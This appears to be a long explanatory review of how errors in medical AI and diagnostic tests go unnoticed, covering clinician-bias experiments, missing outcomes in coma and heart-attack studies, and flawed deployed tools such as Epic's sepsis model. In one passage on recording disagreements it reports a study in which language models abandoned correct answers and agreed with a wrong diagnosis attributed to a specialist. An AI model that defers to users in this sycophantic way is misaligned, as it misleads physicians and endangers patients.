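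Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) included a comparison without AI in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They also tested errors that affect a particular type of patient every time, the kind that matters most for the argument of Froomkin and colleagues. In the experiment, 457 American clinicians saw descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. One of the biased models, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The clinicians' accuracy was 73 per cent without a model, 11.3 percentage points lower with a biased model, and 9.1 points lower when the biased model also displayed a heatmap as an explanation. *AI Consilium* (2026) concludes from this experiment that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

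### Why some reported rates are so low

Some recent studies report much smaller numbers. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists were less accurate after using AI than before in only 0.6 per cent of observations. They adopted an erroneous output in a way the researchers counted as harm in 0.2 per cent of observations.

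These percentages refer to all observations, including the many in which the AI was right. If a model is wrong in 2 of every 100 cases and physicians follow a third of its errors, they adopt a wrong output in 0.7 per cent of all cases. That low figure is reassuring for the average patient, but it is little help in judging whether the remaining errors will come to light. That depends on what happens when the model is wrong, and in this example physicians then follow it a third of the time.

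In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25 per cent, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7 per cent), they gave up a correct judgment because of a wrong estimate. This figure has the same difficulty, since it too is a share of all assessments. The experts changed their judgment to agree with the AI only 67 times, and more than half of those changes were for the worse. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

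### Errors that people learn from the model

A physician who uses a model for months may also learn from it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In their first experiment, 169 psychology students, not physicians, looked at images of dark and light cells and decided whether each sample showed an invented disease. The rule was simple, for example that more dark cells than light ones meant disease.

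Half of the students also saw suggestions from a supposed AI. It was right about 50 of the 60 samples but wrong about the ten with 40 per cent dark cells. Students with the AI misclassified 2.2 of those ten on average, compared with 0.7 for students without it. Students who repeated more of the AI's errors tended to rate it as more accurate.

In a second experiment, with 199 participants, one group classified 60 samples with the AI and then 25 more without it. They kept making the AI's errors after they stopped using it. The participants had learned the rule minutes earlier, and a physician with years of training might be much harder to mislead. But if physicians do pick up a model's errors, the decisions they make without it may not be the unaffected data that Prince and colleagues hoped developers could use. A physician who has learned from the model that a certain kind of patient never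 has a clot may not order a scan for such a patient even when the software is down.

### Whether the human check weakens

Physicians may also become worse at finding disease themselves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy. Physicians still did some examinations without AI, so the study compared examinations without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced physicians found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

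Critics objected that the study was observational and that other things had changed. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period but 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the physicians may have been busier or more tired. Three months also seems a short time for experienced physicians to lose a skill. In the second period, physicians using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the earlier rate without AI. AI normally raises detection, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too.

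The drop is therefore weak evidence of lost skill. It could also have occurred because physicians who had got used to the marks searched less carefully without them. Either change would make physicians less likely to notice what the model has missed. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow similar centres without AI over the same months.

### Physicians who ignore the model

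Physicians also ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some physicians access to GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, there were 50 participants, and the median score was 76 per cent for those with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own, but the combination did not clearly beat the AI alone.

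In *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that is better than physicians must sometimes contradict them, and that physicians don't know what to do with an output that conflicts with their own judgment.

Evidence of this also comes from routine screening. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women, two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms, and radiologists discussed any case that at least one of the three had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the radiologists recalled 14.2 per cent of women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but 4.6 per cent of those whom only the AI had flagged. Of the women recalled, however, 22 per cent of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4 per cent of those flagged by only one radiologist. The radiologists may have recalled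 only the most suspicious of the AI's cases, which would explain part of the difference, but they may also have dismissed some real cancers.

This weakens the assumption that physicians follow a model uniformly. Distrust could have exposed the error in the embolism case, but it can also make a correct flag look like a false alarm in the record, when radiologists dismiss the flag and order no further test.

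### Disagreement as an error signal

When a physician overrules a model, the disagreement can help reveal the model's errors. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 cases in which at least five radiologists contradicted the AI. The radiologists were right in 76 of them (88 per cent), and in 52 of those 76 the AI had missed a fracture. A hospital that reviewed only such cases would find many of the model's errors with little effort, but hospitals rarely have five radiologists read the same image. Physicians may also be readier to correct a machine than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second reader reached the right decision after a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from an AI rather than a colleague.

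Someone has to record when physicians and the model disagree. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises radiologists to write one line every time they overrule the model or accept its output over their own reading. He argues that after a year the notes will show where the tool fails in their department. With a language model, there may be no disagreement to record, because the output tends to match the user's opinion. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) found that the accuracy of five models fell from 53.5–65 per cent to 28.5–44 per cent when the question included a wrong diagnosis attributed to a specialist.

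Reviewing disagreements also does not correct the errors that physicians find convincing. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, physicians overrule 65 of them, and the developer corrects all 65. The other 35 remain because nobody questioned them. The model is now much better, so physicians have more reason to trust it, and if they trust it more, they may overrule fewer of its future errors.

AI assistance also tends to reduce disagreement among physicians. In the fracture study, agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and in the fetal ultrasound study it rose from 26 to 72 per cent. Much of this is an improvement, since physicians who are right more often also agree more often. But when the AI is wrong, fewer physicians disagree with it, which leaves fewer patients whose cases could provide evidence of the error.

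### What happens outside the experiment

Most of these experiments contained far more AI errors than a hospital would tolerate. The AI was wrong in 30 per cent of cases in the Pesapane experiment and in nearly half of the cases that Taib and colleagues selected. Pesapane's team therefore regard their result as a demonstration that radiologists can be misled, not as an estimate of how often this happens in screening. The rate in practice could be higher or lower. Frequent errors may make participants more cautious, while a physician whose model has been right for months may stop checking. But a physician with a real patient has more at stake than someone filling in an online form, as Gaube and colleagues acknowledge about their own experiment.

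Written cases leave out some of the evidence a physician would normally use. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* cautions that its results, which come from text descriptions of breast images, may not apply to radiologists who look at the images themselves. A physician at the bedside can also examine the patient again, ask a colleague or order another test.

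Experiments that use written cases also end at the diagnosis. In practice, a physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis may see the patient get worse and reconsider the next day. The experiments show that physicians often follow wrong outputs, but not how many of those errors would have gone unnoticed.

### Why a consistent error may be harder to notice

Vicente and Matute expected a systematic error to influence people more than occasional random ones. To see why it might, suppose a model gives low scores to 20 of every 100 patients with a clot in the lung, and these 20 have nothing in common. Physicians scan the other 80 and keep finding clots in patients of every kind, so a low score may look odd to them if the patient closely resembles one who had a clot last month.

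Now suppose that all 20 have heart failure, which also causes breathlessness, and that the model gives every patient with heart failure a low score. Physicians who follow it never see a scan that shows a clot in someone with heart failure. From their experience, heart failure seems to explain the breathlessness, and the records contain no contrary cases for retraining the model. The model misses a fifth of the clots in both examples, but the first is the only one in which physicians regularly see evidence that could make them doubt it.

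Once someone suspects a consistent error, scanning a few dozen breathless patients with heart failure could reveal it, whereas random misses have no common feature to search for. But the reason to suspect it would have to come from elsewhere, such as a textbook, a colleague at another hospital or a patient who returns.

None of these experiments directly compared errors concentrated in one type of patient with errors scattered across all types. Jabbour and colleagues showed that clinicians follow concentrated errors, but not whether they would catch more errors if the same number were scattered. A trial could test this by giving one group of physicians ten scattered errors and another group ten concentrated errors, then counting how many each group caught.

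## Clinical records in which missing outcomes could be estimated

The experiments could not count the wrong diagnoses that go unnoticed. To count them, researchers need outcomes that nobody recorded, such as whether a patient who died after treatment stopped would otherwise have woken up. Researchers have found ways to estimate such outcomes for patients in a coma and for emergency patients who may be having a heart attack. Nearly all of this work concerns human judgement and tests older than current AI, so it gives no error rate for any diagnostic model. But it gives some idea of how large an error can grow in ordinary hospital records and what researchers need to find it.

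### A test with almost no recorded errors

To predict whether a patient will recover from a coma after cardiac arrest, physicians can stimulate a nerve in each arm and check whether a signal called the N20 wave appears in the brain. If the wave is missing on both sides, they expect a poor outcome. European guidelines recommend this test for patients who are still comatose after 72 hours, according to Scarpino (2025). Published false positive rates are usually close to zero. But physicians often withdraw life support from patients without the wave, and when those patients die, the prediction is counted as correct.

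Amorim, Ghassemi and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the false positive rate of absent somatosensory evoked potentials*, tried to remove that effect. They could estimate how often physicians had withdrawn life support from patients without the wave for only 14 of their 35 studies. The average was 80 per cent and the median 100 per cent, so in at least half of the 14 studies no patient without the wave had a chance to recover and show that the test was wrong. After adjusting for a withdrawal rate of 80 per cent, they estimated the false positive rate mentioned earlier, 7.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 to 13 per cent.

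A simplified example shows how such a rate could appear close to zero. Suppose 1,000 patients would recover if treatment continued, and 77 of them lack the wave. Physicians withdraw life support from 62 of the 77 (about 80 per cent), who die, and the other 15 recover. The records then contain 938 recoveries, 15 of them without the wave, so the false positive rate appears to be 1.6 per cent. If physicians withdraw life support from all 77, the rate appears to be zero.

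The example assumes that, among patients without the wave, physicians stop treatment as often for those who could recover as for those who could not. An adjustment based on an average withdrawal rate needs an assumption like this. If physicians notice other hopeful signs in some of the 77 and continue treating them, fewer recoveries are missing from the records, and the adjusted rate is too high.

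The reports of recovery may also be unreliable. *SSEP retains its value as predictor of poor outcome following cardiac arrest* (Rothstein, 2019) reviewed reports of patients who recovered although their wave was missing. Many reports lacked clinical details, and some of the recordings had technical problems or were made while the patient's body was severely cooled. Some of these patients may have had a wave that the recording did not pick up. The test itself would then not be at fault, but a physician who misreads a poor recording may still withdraw treatment from someone who could recover.

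Researchers can avoid much of this argument by studying patients in places where physicians seldom withdraw life support. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, cite Italian and Korean studies from such places. One of these, the Italian ProNeCA study (2019), concluded that brain scans and tests of brain activity done within 24 hours accurately predict a poor outcome. Scarpino reports from earlier work that a missing wave accurately predicts a poor outcome even 12 hours after the heart restarts. These results suggest that the test is better than the estimate of 7.7 per cent implies.

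They still assume that patients receive full treatment whatever the physicians expect. Elmer and colleagues point out that physicians who expect a poor outcome may treat less intensively even where they don't withdraw life support. Small numbers also leave the false positive rate uncertain. If 100 patients recover and none of them lacked the wave, the true rate could still be 3 per cent.

### What experts thought would have happened

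Outcomes are also missing for patients without a clear test result. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* describes a cohort in which physicians limited treatment early in about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate. Elmer and colleagues therefore tried to estimate, by asking specialists, how every patient who died after such a decision at one centre in Pittsburgh would have fared with continued treatment.

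Elmer and colleagues began with 2,391 patients who were comatose after cardiac arrest between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 had a poor outcome that was not caused by withdrawal of life support. The other 1,431 died, but their chances of recovery were unclear. Physicians had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because they expected severe brain damage. The remaining 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers included them in this group because physicians might have withheld some treatments.

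The records alone give very little information about whether these 1,431 patients could have recovered. The share of the whole cohort with the potential for a good outcome could be anywhere from 26 per cent, if none of these patients could have recovered, to 86 per cent, if all of them could.

To narrow this range, 38 experts from several countries reviewed the cases in groups of three or four, looking at the original brain scans and EEGs. Each expert then separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

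| Estimated chance of recovery | Deaths where at least one expert thought it this high | Deaths where all experts did |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 913 (64%) | 227 (16%) |
| At least 5% | 443 (31%) | 70 (5%) |
| At least 10% | 203 (14%) | 18 (1%) |

Elmer and colleagues emphasise the 64 per cent, which they describe as patients believed to have had a chance of recovery. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a single expert's estimate of 1 per cent was enough to include a patient, and the median estimate was below 1 per cent. By the experts' estimates, most of these patients would have died or stayed unconscious anyway, but a minority had a chance that some families would have wanted to take.

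No one can check these estimates against real outcomes. The researchers mixed in 30 patients who had good outcomes, and the experts did give each of them at least a 25 per cent chance of one. But the experts saw information on these patients up to the day of discharge, which should have made the task easier. When they judged the 1,431 patients who died, they knew about the death. They had also learned to judge such patients in a field where a death after withdrawal seems to confirm the prognosis, so they may share the pessimism that the study was meant to measure.

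The timing of decisions gives some independent support for their doubts. Half of the withdrawals for expected brain damage took place within 76 hours of the arrest, but a quarter of the patients who woke up took longer than 91 hours to do so.

### Patients whose treatment continued

Many deaths after severe head injury also follow a decision to stop treatment. *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients* reports that 170 of 596 patients in two Dutch trauma centres died in hospital, and that 71 per cent of those deaths followed withdrawal of treatment. But physicians and families don't always make the same decision for similar patients. Harvard Gazette's *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (2024) notes that no guideline or precise algorithm determines who is likely to recover. A patient whose treatment continued may therefore show researchers what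 would have happened to a similar patient whose treatment stopped, if it had continued.

*Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Sanders et al., 2024) makes this comparison with data from TRACK-TBI, a study of head injuries at 18 American trauma centres. It calculates each patient's probability of withdrawal from characteristics such as age and injury severity, then matches patients who died after withdrawal with patients who had a similar probability but whose treatment continued.

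Of the 90 patients who had died after withdrawal, 80 had a match. Of the 56 matched patients whom the researchers could follow for six months, 31 died. More than 30 per cent of the survivors, or roughly one in seven of those followed, regained at least partial independence. The results were worse for patients with a high probability of withdrawal. In the group with a probability of 27 to 70 per cent, nobody had reached partial independence by six months, though two had by twelve. The ten patients without a match were apparently the oldest and most severely injured, and the records contain no comparable patients.

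Matching assumes that the recorded characteristics explain, apart from chance, who had treatment withdrawn. But physicians also see things that no database contains, and families know what the patient would have wanted. In *Accounting for Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Healy, Edlow and Bodien (2025) used simulated patients to test how much this matters. They created 10,000 data sets of 500 patients each, in which 27.5 per cent of patients would have a good outcome if treatment continued. They then simulated withdrawal, which removed some of the outcomes, and tried to recover the 27.5 per cent figure in three ways.

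One approach was to leave out the patients who died after withdrawal, and another was to count them all as having poor outcomes. The third method, weighting, relies on the same assumption as matching. If only a quarter of patients of a certain kind continue treatment, each patient who continues is counted four times, to stand in for the three whose outcomes are missing.

| Who has treatment withdrawn | Estimate leaving them out | Estimate counting them as poor outcomes | Estimate with weighting |
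|---|---|---|---|
| Patients chosen at random | 27.5% | 20.7% | 27.6% |
| Only patients who would have done badly | 36.9% | 27.5% | 34.8% |
| Depends on recorded characteristics | 33.0% | 24.8% | 27.6% |
| Depends on recorded characteristics and an unrecorded one | 34.1% | 25.4% | 28.2% |

The second row matters most for the study by Sanders and colleagues. In that row, physicians never withdraw treatment from anyone who could recover, yet weighting produces an estimate well above the true figure. A researcher who trusted it would wrongly conclude that physicians had let recoverable patients die. Researchers cannot tell from the records which row applies. Healy and colleagues consider the last row the most realistic, and there the weighted estimate was within a percentage point of the true figure. But in their simulation the unrecorded characteristic affected the outcome no more than any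 of the six recorded ones did, and one with a stronger effect would cause a larger error.

An error can also stay hidden when researchers stop following patients too early. In January 2026, Shawn Eagle and colleagues in Pittsburgh published a matched study that followed patients with severe head injuries for two years. More than a third of those who were fully dependent after three months regained at least partial independence by the end, according to UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026). NR Times' *Early care withdrawal may limit recovery after severe TBI, study suggests* adds that nearly one in four survivors reached that level between six and 24 months after the injury. A study that records outcomes at six months classifies these survivors' outcomes as poor and counts a prediction that they would not recover as correct.

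Eagle's team also looked at IMPACT, a statistical model that estimates the risk of death or severe disability after a head injury. Some patients with a high predicted risk later became independent. The model may still be right, since a risk of 80 per cent means that one in five patients will do better. But if physicians had withdrawn treatment from everyone with that score, nobody would have seen that one in five could do better.

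### Heart attacks that nobody tested for

The largest study of this kind concerns emergency patients who may have a blocked coronary artery. To find out for certain, physicians must insert an instrument into the arteries, sometimes after a stress test of the heart. Both procedures are expensive and inserting the instrument can cause harm, so physicians test only a few patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, analysed 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Physicians ordered a test after 2.9 per cent of these visits, and 14.6 per cent of the tested patients went on to have a stent or bypass operation, which the researchers counted as a positive result.

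They trained a model to predict that result from 16,405 pieces of information available when the patient arrived. Among tested patients kept out of the training data, only 1 per cent of tests were positive in the tenth with the lowest predicted risk, compared with 55 per cent in the tenth with the highest. The recorded results therefore showed that physicians had ordered many unnecessary tests.

Finding the patients whom physicians should have tested was much harder. Physicians had ordered a test in only 38 per cent of visits where the predicted risk was as high as that of the top fifth of tested patients. If the model was right about the rest, physicians had missed a great many heart attacks, but the records contained no test results for these patients that could confirm it.

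*The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, named the problem that arises when labels exist only for cases in which someone made a certain decision, and that decision depended partly on information the researcher doesn't have. For example, an emergency physician may leave a patient untested because he looks well or his electrocardiogram is normal. Neither fact is in the model's data, and the model was trained only on patients whose condition had worried physicians enough to order a test.

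Mullainathan and Obermeyer show that the model's predictions would have been misleading on their own, because physicians had often been right not to test patients it rated as high-risk. Taken at face value, the predictions implied 2,738 more positive tests among the untested high-risk patients, but the actual number in that part of the data was 266. When the researchers added ECG recordings to the model, the predicted risk fell for 97.5 per cent of the patients who had one, including all of the untested patients with the highest risk.

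This part of the study concerns an AI model directly, and the missing labels made the model overestimate risk rather than underestimate it. A hospital that followed the model would have ordered thousands of tests, most of which would have come back negative, so the error would have been noticed quickly.

#### What happened to the untested patients

To separate the physicians' mistakes from the model's, Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened to the untested patients in the next 30 days. They counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and heart attacks that a physician diagnosed later. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2 per cent. The risk among all untested patients was 1.1 per cent, so physicians were right not to test most of them. But it was 15.6 per cent in the group with the highest predicted risk and 6.8 per cent in the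 next group. Together these groups made up less than 1 per cent of the untested patients, so the average stayed low despite their high risk.

If the physicians knew about the danger but decided that these patients were too frail for an operation, they would at least have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless and helps with other treatment decisions. Many of the high-risk patients had not had one, and 4.3 per cent of those patients had an event within 30 days. Among high-risk patients who had not had a troponin test, a blood test for damage to the heart muscle, 6.6 per cent did.

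This method assumes that an event within a month points to a blockage that was present at the visit. Some of the deaths may have had other causes. But the researchers probably also missed some events, because apart from deaths, they could count only those that brought the patient back to the same health system.

#### Busy shifts and cautious shifts

Their other method used differences between the people on duty. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues had developed the idea for bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant will commit a crime before trial only if the judge releases him. But some judges release more defendants than others. If judges receive cases more or less at random, the lenient judges' records show what happens when defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed go free. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used such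 differences to compare an algorithm with judges.

In the emergency department, the nurses who first see a patient can influence whether the physician orders a test, for instance by mentioning that he was sweating. Physicians therefore tested more patients on some nursing shifts than on others. A patient's shift depended on when he arrived, and the researchers adjusted for the hour, the day of the week and the time of year.

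Among patients with the highest predicted risk, about a third fewer died within a year when they arrived during the highest-testing shifts instead of the lowest-testing ones, a difference of roughly 2.5 percentage points. Across all patients, those who arrived during high-testing shifts did no better on average than the others, which would normally suggest that the extra tests were wasted.

For this to be an effect of testing, the shifts must have received similar patients and not differed in other ways that affect survival. The patients' age, sex, income and risk factors did not differ noticeably. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also argue that if care had been better in general, patients at low risk of a heart attack would have benefited too, and they did not. That argument is weaker, since attentive nurses might help the sickest patients most, even without prompting a test.

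The size of the effect is hard to judge because the paper gives two very different estimates of how much testing varied. In the first, 16.8 per cent of the highest-risk patients would be tested on Monday evenings in the tenth of shifts with the least testing, and 19.9 per cent in the tenth with the most. Three extra tests per 100 patients could hardly prevent two or three deaths. The second estimate, which groups shifts by their estimated tendency to test, gives 5.8 and 32.3 per cent. On those figures, about ten extra tests would prevent one death, a large benefit but a possible one in a group where 43 per cent of tests were positive. The underlying estimate is also only about twice its standard error. It is therefore safer to conclude that testing helped these patients than that it cut their deaths by a third.

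The number of patients whom physicians should have tested is just as uncertain. Mullainathan and Obermeyer put it between 15.6 and 99.5 per cent of the number physicians did test, depending on the assumptions. In a national sample of 4.4 million visits by patients with Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for older people, they estimated at least 17.9 per cent. That sample had no data on shifts, so they based this estimate only on later events.

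### Why a single model would remove the evidence

Several of these estimates were possible because people made different decisions about similar patients. Italian physicians continued treatment that physicians elsewhere might have stopped. American families and physicians differed in their decisions about similar head injuries, as did triage nurses about similar chest pain. The researchers had no comparison for patients about whom everyone made the same decision. Sanders and colleagues found no match for ten patients, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer acknowledge that they cannot learn from comparing shifts about patients whom even the highest-testing shifts never tested.

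Suppose the hospital now gives every shift the same model, and the model wrongly assigns a low risk to patients whose only symptom is nausea. Before, one shift tested 10 of every 100 such patients and another tested 2, so a researcher could compare the two groups' test results and later deaths. If both shifts follow the model, neither tests any of these patients.

The difference would not return if some hospitals tested more, because a hospital with a lower threshold works further down the same list, and the patients with nausea are at the bottom of it. Human physicians varied in a less orderly way. In the heart attack study, low-testing shifts tested fewer patients at every level of predicted risk, not just fewer of those who didn't need a test. The highest-testing shifts tested 3 per cent of even the lowest-risk patients. This variation wasted tests on some patients and denied them to others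 who needed them, but it also produced results for many kinds of patients. A good model would prevent much of that harm, and in doing so would end the supply of data about the patients it ranks wrongly.

Physicians who overrule the model would restore some variation in who is tested, but they don't overrule it at random, whereas a patient's arrival time has little to do with how ill he is. Unless the records contain the physician's reason, comparing tested with untested patients runs into the problem that Healy and colleagues simulated. Hospitals that use different models, or none, would provide better comparisons as long as they treat similar patients. A hospital could also create variation deliberately by random assignment.

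Agreement between experts would also be weaker evidence if they had all seen the same AI output first. In 518 of the deaths that Elmer and colleagues reviewed, all the experts put the chance of recovery below 1 per cent. Because the experts judged separately, their agreement is some evidence that these patients could not have recovered, even if they share a professional bias.

Uniform use of a model would interfere less with the method that counts later events, because heart attacks that the model misses still lead to deaths and returns to hospital, whichever shift is on duty. But someone has to count those events in the right group of patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found their group by sorting the untested patients with a model that had played no part in the decision to test. If a hospital used the model that had made the decision, all the untested patients would have a low predicted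 risk, and those with nausea would be scattered among thousands who were well. Finding them would take a second model that did not make the same mistake, or a physician who already suspected it.

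## Deployed systems: who found the errors, how, and after how long

Researchers have found serious faults in several systems that hospitals had used for years. In each case, they found the faults by comparing the system's outputs with a later event or a measurement, such as a cancer, a death or a blood test. These comparisons were most informative when that evidence was least affected by the outputs physicians had seen.

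### Mammograms and the cancers that followed

In 1998 the FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms, software that marks suspicious areas for the radiologist to review. Within three years a tenth of American mammography facilities used it, although no one had tested it on a large scale in ordinary practice. Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first such test nine years after the approval. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports that they analysed 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities, seven of which introduced the software during the study.

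With the software, radiologists recalled 32 per cent more women for further tests, and 20 per cent more women had a biopsy, but early detection did not clearly improve. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent. Fenton's team estimated that for every additional woman whose cancer the software helped to find, radiologists recalled 156 women without cancer, 14 of whom had an unnecessary biopsy.

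To count missed cancers as well as false alarms, Fenton's team used the records of 2,351 women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening. A tumour that both the software and the radiologist had missed could still enter those records if the woman later felt a lump. The facilities without the software showed how radiologists performed without it.

Not everyone accepted the result. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study by Gromet's group in which the software helped a single reader find more cancers, with only a small increase in recalls. A larger study, published 17 years after the software's approval, supported Fenton's result. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) found that the software improved no measure of accuracy. It used more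 than 625,000 mammograms that 271 radiologists had read at 66 facilities, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). Fenton then called for Medicare to stop paying for the software, as The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* reports.

By then, it had also become harder to compare readings made with and without the software. Judging by the figures in 2 Minute Medicine's *Computer aided detection not associated with improved accuracy in digital screening mammography*, radiologists had used it for about four in five of the mammograms, which dated from 2003 to 2009. If every facility had adopted it, the researchers could still have counted missed cancers, but they could not have determined whether radiologists would have missed fewer without it.

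### A cost score that matched its own label

Obermeyer and Mullainathan, who studied the untested emergency patients, also helped find a fault in a commercial risk score. Hospitals used the score to choose patients with complex illnesses for a programme of extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined its use at one academic hospital, with data from 2013 to 2015, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

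The score used a patient's predicted cost of care to estimate how ill the patient was. But at this hospital, caring for Black patients cost less than caring for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so the score rated them as healthier than they were. At the level that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients.

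A developer who compared predicted with actual costs would have found nothing wrong, because the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Retraining the score on newer costs would probably have preserved the error, since patients who missed the extra care would have continued to cost less. The researchers found the error by counting diagnoses and looking at results such as blood pressure and blood sugar. The diagnosis counts may have understated the difference in illness, because patients who see physicians less often receive fewer diagnoses.

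The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of cost and illness, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84 per cent. The fault had gone unpublished for at least four years, although the patients' records contained the evidence throughout.

### Two risk scores in the pandemic

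At the University of Pennsylvania, a model flags cancer patients who are likely to die within six months, so that oncologists can talk with them about their wishes. Parikh, Zhang and colleagues compared its predictions with patients' deaths and found that the share of dying patients it flagged fell by about 7 percentage points during the pandemic (*Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, 2022). This was probably because patients had fewer laboratory tests, which left the model with less information. The AUC and calibration hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only those figures would have missed the decline.

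Death is a good standard for such a check because it is largely independent of the model's prediction. A conversation about dying may lead a patient to refuse treatment and die sooner, but this effect must be far smaller than when physicians withdraw life support from a patient in a coma.

In a larger and more recent case, the Veterans Health Administration uses a score to estimate each patient's risk of death or hospital admission within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores of 7.2 million veterans. The share of flagged patients who died or were admitted to hospital fell from 18.3 per cent for the 2016 scores to 14.3 per cent for the 2020 scores, which meant 18,288 more false positives. The administration introduced this version in January 2019, six and a half years before the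 study appeared.

Most of the decline may have been due to a fall in deaths and hospital admissions. The algorithm flags the tenth of patients with the highest scores, however many patients fall ill. In the first period 3.76 per cent of all veterans died or went into hospital, and in the last only 2.97 per cent did. The algorithm flagged about 48 per cent of the veterans who died or went into hospital in both periods. Even if that percentage had stayed exactly the same, the share of flags that were correct would have fallen to 14.4 per cent. This would also explain why Kolla and colleagues could not reduce the decline by removing the inputs that had changed most.

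Hospital admission depends partly on people's decisions, and many people put off hospital care during the pandemic. Some of the additional false positives may therefore have been veterans who were ill enough that they would have been admitted in 2017. Researchers cannot tell from the records alone which of these veterans were ill and which were well.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the medical record software that more than half of American hospitals and health systems were using by 2021. In 2018 it released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model in its information sheet.

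Three years after the release, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan calculated an AUC of 0.63 from almost 40,000 stays at their own hospital. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the difference. Epic had identified patients with sepsis from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had acted. The model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12 per cent of them had sepsis. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but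 that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and of little clinical use.

#### Scores from before the physician acts

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then examined how well the model predicted sepsis before physicians recognised it. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020, and 3,766 of the patients had sepsis. In 85 per cent of those cases, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to assess sepsis) before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

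| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so its score could rise because a physician already suspected sepsis. The model would therefore have looked excellent to a hospital that included every score in its evaluation, even though the scores mostly reflected suspicions physicians already had.

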